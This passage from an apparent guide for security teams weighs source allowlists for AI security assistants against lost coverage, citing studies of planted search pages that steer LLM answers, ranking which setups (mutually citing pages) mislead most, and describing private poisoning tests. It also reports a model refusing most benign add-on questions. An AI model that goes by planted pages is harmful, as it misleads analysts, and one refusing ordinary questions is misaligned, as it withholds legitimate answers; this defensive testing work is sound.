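CrowdStrike's September 2026 page describes agents that share "one memory of the environment" but doesn't explain what goes into that memory or whether customers can edit it. Both are worth asking about, because a shared memory could spread one agent's mistake to the others.

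### Getting an answer the team can rely on

A broad question such as "does your assistant use public data?" invites a broad reply. It is better to send the same narrow question about each part of the product:

> Can text from a public web page we have not approved reach this feature's model, including through stored reports, partner data or connected tools? If so, which setting stops it?

The vendor's reply should be dated and should name the feature and version. If the team buys the product because of a restriction, the contract should describe that restriction and require the vendor to give notice before changing it.

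The acceptance tests for a home-built assistant also work on a purchased one, but the test page should describe invented malware rather than an invented printer. Microsoft warns that Security Copilot is less reliable on subjects outside security, so a question about a printer might fail for reasons unrelated to web access. The page should tell human readers plainly that it is a test, so that nobody copies the invented malware into a real threat feed.

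In Security Copilot, the team can ask about the invented malware with Public web on and then off, run the external-article promptbook on the test page, and repeat the question with each agent that accepts one. In Google Threat Intelligence, the team can add the word "curated" to the prompt and look for Google Search among the tools the assistant used. In Charlotte AI, it should test the chat, the ready-made threat intelligence agents and every custom agent with an outside connection.

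If the invented malware appears in an answer, the team knows that web text can get into the assistant's answers. The team again needs to ask many different questions before concluding that it can't, especially if the product searches only "in certain cases".

The team should also save a dated copy of every page it relied on. A customer who bought Charlotte AI in 2024 because it used only Falcon data would need a saved copy of the data sheet to show what CrowdStrike had promised.

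## Testing whether the restriction is worth its cost in coverage

An acceptance test shows whether a source limit works, but not whether the team is better off with it. An allowlist excludes legitimate pages along with planted ones, so the team has to weigh the wrong answers it prevents against the answers the assistant can no longer give. How many wrong answers it prevents depends on how often planted pages appear in search results and how often they mislead the assistant when they do.

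### When a planted page is already in the results

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how often planted pages mislead a model that has received them. Its test, SearchGEO, put 44 questions to 13 models. Each question asked for a recommendation on health, finance, law or consumer IT, such as which password manager to use. Software between the model and the search engine replaced one or three of the ten results with pages promoting an invented product or service, and the researchers counted the answers that recommended it.

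The attack success rate averaged 13.4%, ranging from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. It also depended on what the researchers planted.

| Planted material | Average success, all questions | Average success, consumer IT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden text with instructions to the model | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Hidden text with false facts | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| A false snippet for a neutral page | 1.2% | 1.4% |
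| One page with forged authority | 14.2% | 23.8% |
| Three apparently independent pages | 24.8% | 38.5% |
| Three pages, the later ones citing the earlier | 37.2% | 65.7% |

Hidden instructions almost never worked, but visible false claims often did. The consumer IT questions, which covered antivirus programs and encrypted storage, are the closest to security work.

Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 39%, 55% and 77% of cases with one, two and three apparently independent pages, but repeating a single page had little effect. An attacker who invented two more security companies to agree with ExampleSec would therefore probably mislead more assistants, and merging identical claims would not prevent this if each company's post gave different evidence. Moving the three pages down the results made no significant difference, whereas in FORGE a single altered page had most of its effect at the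 top of the results.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got a perfect score, but it gave no useful answers in a side test where the researchers asked ten questions seeking add-ons to OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, and left the search results unaltered. In eight of its answers, it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons altogether. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten questions well, but when the researchers planted an invented add-on, it recommended that add-on all ten times. If a test counts only successful attacks, a model that refuses everything will get the best score.

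SearchGEO assumes that planted pages always reach the search results, so its rates are too high to use as estimates of how often open search goes wrong. It also assumes that attackers don't control government sites, university sites or Wikipedia, so it leaves out attacks that use hijacked subdomains or uploaded files on those sites. Chen, Ren and colleagues warn that their figures do not predict real-world attack rates.

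### How often planted pages get that far

A study led by researchers at Fudan University, *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026), found a much more reassuring result. The team collected 1,000 real websites that had got into Google's results through traditional tricks, such as stuffing pages with popular keywords or building networks of junk sites that link to each other. They ran the matching queries three times on each of nine AI search products. The products stopped over 99.78% of the attacks, meaning that their answers did not cite the site.

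Of the spam attacks that got as far as a search, the retrieval step kept an average of 98.2% from reaching the model. One reason is that these products usually reword a query before searching. When the researchers sent the reworded queries to Google, 98.16% no longer returned the spam site. Rewording offers little protection when the question is about `updates-winsecure[.]com`, because any useful rewording still contains the domain name.

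Another reason is that some products often didn't search. ChatGPT skipped the search for 75.8% of the queries, sometimes because the query broke its safety rules but more often because it treated the query as a statement. A security assistant that always searches doesn't get the protection that skipping a search provides. The tested versions were also old, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5.

When retrieval returned a spam site, the products cited it 14.8% of the time on average, close to SearchGEO's average of 13.4%. The match is partly luck, since SearchGEO counted recommendations rather than citations, and some products retrieved only a handful of spam sites. But it suggests that most of the gap between the studies arises before the model reads anything.

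Newer methods did better in tests by the Fudan team, which built 450 sites, some using techniques aimed at AI search and others for comparison. The most effective techniques were filling a page with the reworded queries that a product is likely to send and splitting the text into short passages. On several products, these roughly doubled a site's share of the results compared with an untreated site. However, the prompts restricted each search to the researchers' own domain, so the test sites competed only with each other, and the experiment doesn't show how often these techniques beat honest pages on the open web.

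Field measurements come from shopping and banking, where criminals have long published fake pages. In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it.

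*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports risky sites in about 9% of 6,795 answers, with roughly 5% of all answers recommending one. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month, which is a reason not to treat any single figure as stable. Questions about a brand's regional shops, which sometimes don't exist, produced risky sites in 16% of answers. This resembles the problem with a brand-new domain, where no official page competes with the false one.

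Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports a lower rate than Podqi's. Netcraft asked four AI search products how to log in to large banks and retailers, and found malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 answers. Podqi counted suspected counterfeit sellers and abandoned domains as well as impostors, and included smaller brands, so its higher rate is not surprising.

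The four studies measure different parts of one product:

share of all questions answered wrongly = share that meet a planted page × share of those answered wrongly

SearchGEO sets the first factor to 100% and measures the second. The Fudan study's 99.78% mostly reflects how rarely crude spam reaches the model. Podqi and Netcraft measured the combined result on live products, though they counted risky links rather than wrong answers. No published rate appears to exist for security questions, so a team has to estimate its own.

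### Where security facts first appear

How much coverage a restriction loses depends on where the answers are published. Reports that attackers are exploiting a flaw come from many sources. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities with their first evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year, and 79 sources were first to report at least one of them.

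| First to report | Vulnerabilities | Share of 495 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patchstack | 70 | 14% |
| CrowdSec | 64 | 13% |
| ShadowServer | 57 | 12% |
| VulnCheck | 37 | 7% |
| Wordfence | 20 | 4% |
| CISA | 19 | 4% |
| The other 73 sources together | 228 | 46% |

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells this kind of data and benefits if official sources look incomplete. But the pattern was similar in 2025. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) lists 118 first reporters for 884 vulnerabilities, while CISA added 245 vulnerabilities to its catalogue that year.

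CISA is the only one of the top six on the German manufacturer's list, but omitting the other five is less harmful than it sounds. Patchstack and Wordfence specialise in plugins for WordPress, a website system the manufacturer does not use. A listed publisher may also repeat a report the next day, in which case the restriction only delays the assistant's answer.

Some attacks start before there is a CVE number to search for. In Garrity's data for the first half of 2026, 23% of the vulnerabilities had evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE record appeared. Garrity explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that attackers exploit some flaws after a public advisory appears but before the CVE record does. An assistant that searches only for CVE numbers will miss these attacks even if it can search the open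 web, so it should also search for the product's name.

#### Delays in official databases

Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* reports an average delay of 15.2 days between a flaw's first disclosure and its entry in the National Vulnerability Database. The figure is based on flaws from 2024 and 2025 for which Tenable, a maker of vulnerability scanners, had its own coverage. A few very late entries could account for much of this average.

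Part of the delay arises before the database receives anything. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025) examined 47 CVE numbers that appeared in security advisories or bug bounty reports but not in the database. It attributes 31 of the gaps to organisations that had assigned a number but were late to publish the record. Adding the CVE Program's own site to an allowlist would not have filled those 31 gaps.

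*Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) found that 46% of the long-lived flaws it studied reached the database late, sometimes after the developers had fixed them. Mailing lists and issue trackers often held context that the official records lacked. Outsiders can usually post on those pages, so the narrow entries that keep out planted comments also exclude some of the earliest genuine evidence.

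The database is also less complete than it used to be. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would no longer add details such as product lists to every entry, because submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. According to SecurityWeek (2026), NIST now gives priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue, in software that federal agencies use and in officially designated critical software. It moved other entries from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

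The manufacturer's list includes NIST's database as a source of independent severity scores, but NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the organisation that assigned the CVE number has supplied one. That organisation is often the product's maker, so the assistant may find the maker's score both in the database and on the maker's own site. The team can ask NIST by email to score a particular flaw, or find another independent source.

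#### The sites that CVE records cite

CVE records link to further information, some of it on code hosts. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities at Luxembourg's national response centre, CIRCL. Of these, 3,168 had no fix date in the machine-readable records, but 821 of those had a reference tagged "patch", and for 182 the reference led to a proposed or completed change in the product's source code. An allowlist without code hosts excludes that evidence. The tag alone doesn't prove that a usable fix exists, since the change may not be in any release yet.

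A team can use the same records to make a quick first estimate of coverage. It downloads the CVE records for the products it owns, extracts the cited addresses, and counts how many records cite at least one permitted site. Any frequently cited host that is missing from the list is a candidate for a new entry, preferably one limited to a specific path.

#### Overlap between sources

Adding feeds doesn't always add evidence. GCVE's *KEV catalogs* compares several catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities by the type of evidence they rely on. Of 3,135 vulnerabilities, 32% had both first-hand observations, such as attacks on a decoy server, and reports passed on from others. Another 58% had only reports, and 10% had only observations. A team whose trusted feeds all relay reports would therefore probably gain more from a feed that runs its own decoys than from another that relays reports.

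Coverage also varies by maker. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) tracked flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. For the large technology firms in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, the first public evidence of exploitation typically appeared on the day of publication. For Chinese vulnerabilities, the median was 175 days after publication. Attackers may have started exploiting these later, or fewer people may have been watching for exploitation. Either way, an assistant with good average coverage can still find almost nothing about a particular product.

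### Replaying past questions

To find out how many of its own questions an allowlist would leave unanswered, a team can put past questions to the assistant again under different source limits. It can't get this number from published figures. The team has to score whether the answers are correct. The quality score in the Co-STORM blocking test was weak because it measured how well answers read instead.

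1. Take about 300 questions from past tickets, in the proportions in which analysts ask them. Include some that nobody could answer at the time.
2. Have an analyst write the right answer to each question as of the day it arose, with the date and place of its first publication.
3. Recreate the search results for that day as closely as possible.
4. Run every question under open search, the allowlist, and trusted-first search, which turns to the open web only when the permitted sites have no answer. Keep the model, the instructions and the maximum number of searches the same.
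5. Have someone score the answers without knowing which setting produced them.

| Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | The answer was right, or the assistant said "uncertain" when nothing reliable was public |
| Late | The permitted sources had the right answer, but only after the analyst needed it |
| Missing | The assistant gave no answer, although a right one was public somewhere |
| Wrong | The assistant stated something false or gave a verdict that the evidence did not support |

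The team reruns each unanswered question with the results from one, three and seven days later to tell late answers from missing ones. An answer that arrives three days late may be fine for planning next month's updates but useless during an attack.

Recreating old search results is the hardest step, because a search engine's date filter can't undo later edits to a page and web archives hold only some pages. The team can avoid this problem in future by saving the results and page texts from every search the assistant makes. In the meantime, the team can replay the most recent questions, because the web has changed least since they were asked.

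The model may also have been trained on the answer since the question arose. The team can check by running each question once with search turned off. If the model answers correctly, the team should drop the question, because it can't be used to measure what any source contributed.

The team should also take each reference date from the original report of exploitation. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 2,401 of their 3,756 exploitation dates were only the day a catalogue listed the flaw. Catalogues also list old flaws in batches, as CISA did with 287 on its catalogue's first day in 2021. If the team treated such a date as the day the exploitation became known, an allowlist containing CISA would look more timely than it was. In an early version of the same study, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually dates when someone published attack code.

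### Adding planted pages to a private copy

The second round measures wrong answers under attack. The team picks perhaps 60 of the questions, writes false pages for them, and inserts these pages into its saved copy of the search results, much as SearchGEO did. It never publishes the pages. The team also runs each question without the planted pages, to separate the effect of the attack from the model's ordinary mistakes.

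The planted pages need realistic addresses. If they were all on new, unlisted domains, the allowlist would block every one and appear to work perfectly. Some should therefore be in places the real list allows, such as a forum on a vendor's domain or a file on a permitted code host. The software should insert the pages before it applies the domain filter, so that the filter treats them like any other result.

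For each false claim, the team can test one page, three pages that seem independent, and three pages that cite one another. The two three-page setups succeeded most often in SearchGEO. A serious attacker could produce these pages cheaply, since SearchGEO used a small language model to draft its planted pages.

An attack can partly succeed. When SearchGEO's pages cited one another, 15% of the answers that didn't recommend the invented product still moved noticeably towards it. In a security test, the equivalent might be an answer that changes from "malicious" to "uncertain". The team should record such changes separately from wrong verdicts, because they can delay a response even when the alert stays open.

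Sixty questions give only a rough rate. If 12 answers are wrong, the measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 32%. The team should also repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the software around it. When Chen, Ren and colleagues ran three models inside OpenClaw with nearly its standard settings, the attack success rate fell for two and rose for Gemini 3 Flash, by 32 percentage points when the attack used a single page with forged authority.

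### The break-even sum

The two rounds supply most of what the team needs to compare the settings. Call a question poisoned if open search returns a planted page for it, and let:

- *p* be the share of questions that are poisoned
- *m* be the extra share of questions that the restriction leaves unanswered
- *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the shares of poisoned questions that the assistant answers wrongly without and with the restriction
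- *r* be the cost of a wrong answer divided by the cost of a missing one

The restriction pays when *p* × (*w*₁ − *w*₂) × *r* is greater than *m*. The break-even share of poisoned questions is therefore:

*p*\* = *m* / ((*w*₁ − *w*₂) × *r*)

Suppose an allowlist raises the share of unanswered questions by 15 percentage points and cuts wrong answers on poisoned questions from 20% to 2%. These figures are hypothetical. If a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as a missing one, the restriction is worthwhile when more than 0.15 / (0.18 × 20), or about 4.2%, of questions are poisoned. At that rate, 1,000 questions include about 42 poisoned ones, and the allowlist prevents about 7.5 wrong answers, which would do as much harm as the 150 missing answers it causes. If a wrong answer does 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.8%.

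A team can estimate the cost ratio by comparing the working time lost to a wrong answer with the time lost to a missing one. When an answer is missing, an analyst might spend ten minutes looking elsewhere. Suppose one wrong answer in 50 lets an intrusion continue, and cleaning up after an intrusion takes 1,000 hours. The average wrong answer then adds 20 hours of work, 120 times as much as a missing one, and the threshold is about 0.7%.

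The share of poisoned questions is the hardest input to estimate. Figures from other subjects won't settle it, since Podqi's 9% and Netcraft's 1.7% fall on opposite sides of the 4.2% threshold. It is better to check the pages that the assistant retrieved for a sample of real questions. If the team finds no planted page in 300 questions, the true share is probably below 1%, because a share of 1% would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). That would be evidence against the allowlist at a cost ratio of 20, but would not quite settle the question at 100.

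Even a clean sample can understate the risk, because a reviewer can miss a convincing planted page and the share of planted pages can rise overnight if an attacker targets the company. The team should check how its decision would change if the share were several times higher than the sample suggests.

#### Ordinary mistakes

The formula assumes that the restriction makes no difference to questions without a planted page. But honest web pages can be wrong and permitted pages can be out of date, so the restriction can remove or add errors on these questions, and even a small change affects the result. If the allowlist adds one wrong answer per 100 clean questions, the threshold at a cost ratio of 20 rises from 4.2% to about 9%. If it removes one per 100, the restriction is worthwhile even when there are no planted pages, because the saving of 0.01 × 20 = 0.20 exceeds the 0.15 lost through reduced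 coverage.

A difference of one answer per 100 is only three answers in a replay of 300 questions, which could easily be chance. Before relying on it, the team should read the wrong answers and check whether the sources caused them.

#### Comparing all three settings

Comparing only open search with an allowlist can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose trusted-first search gives wrong answers to 12% of poisoned questions and leaves 2 percentage points more questions unanswered than open search, perhaps because it sometimes accepts a permitted page that doesn't answer the question. The table shows the total harm per 1,000 questions, measured in missing answers, with each wrong answer counted as 20 missing ones.

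| Share of questions poisoned | Open search | Trusted-first search | Allowlist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | **40** | 44 | 154 |
| 4% | 160 | **116** | 166 |
| 10% | 400 | 260 | **190** |

When 4% of questions are poisoned, open search and the allowlist do about equally well, and trusted-first search does clearly better than both. With these inputs, trusted-first search is the best choice at any rate between 1.25% and 6.5%. Re-ranking helped only modestly in FORGE, but the team can add it as a fourth column if they are considering it.

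### Three uses with different thresholds

The assistant does several jobs, and an average over all questions can obscure the differences between them. The next table applies the same calculation to three of these jobs. For all three, the allowlist cuts wrong answers on poisoned questions from 20% to 2%, and the other inputs are again assumptions.

| Use | Extra questions unanswered | Cost of a wrong answer relative to a missing one | Break-even share |
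| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch lookup | 2 points | 20 | 0.6% |
| Breaking incident | 40 points | 10 | 22% |
| Automatic alert closure | 15 points | 100 | 0.8% |

If 2% of questions were poisoned, the allowlist would be worth the lost coverage for patch lookup and automatic closure, but not for a breaking incident. A single policy for all three would either leave patch lookup and automatic closure exposed or leave analysts without information during an incident.

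An allowlist loses little coverage in patch lookup because the product's maker normally announces the fix. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found dated evidence of a fix for only 590 exploited vulnerabilities, but 532 of those dates came from Red Hat or Microsoft, both of which are on the manufacturer's list. That share overstates typical coverage, since these two companies are unusually good at publishing machine-readable dates. A smaller maker may announce its fixes on an ordinary web page, which the team has to find and add to the list. After that, searching the open web adds little.

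In the first days of an incident, trusted-first search with a separate open-web section works better than an allowlist. The maker may have published nothing, and the best evidence may be on a researcher's blog or a code host. A missing answer also does more harm than usual while attackers are active, which lowers the cost ratio. A person reads each answer and can check it before acting. The share of poisoned questions may be highest then, because attackers can guess what everyone is searching for, but it would have to exceed a fifth for the allowlist to be the better choice under these inputs.

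The domain list is part of the search tool's configuration, so the team's software can apply a different setting to each job. The software should choose the setting based on where the question came from, such as the patch-planning system or the alert queue. If the model could choose, text in an alert might cause it to pick the open web.

The case for a restriction is strongest when software closes alerts automatically, because nobody reads the answer before the alert disappears, and an unanswered question only sends the alert to an analyst. The 15 points in the table probably also overstate the loss. Open-web evidence alone must not close an alert, so many of the answers that the allowlist removes could not have closed one. If only 3 of the 15 points were answers that the software could have acted on, the threshold would fall from 0.8% to under 0.2%, or about one poisoned question in 600.
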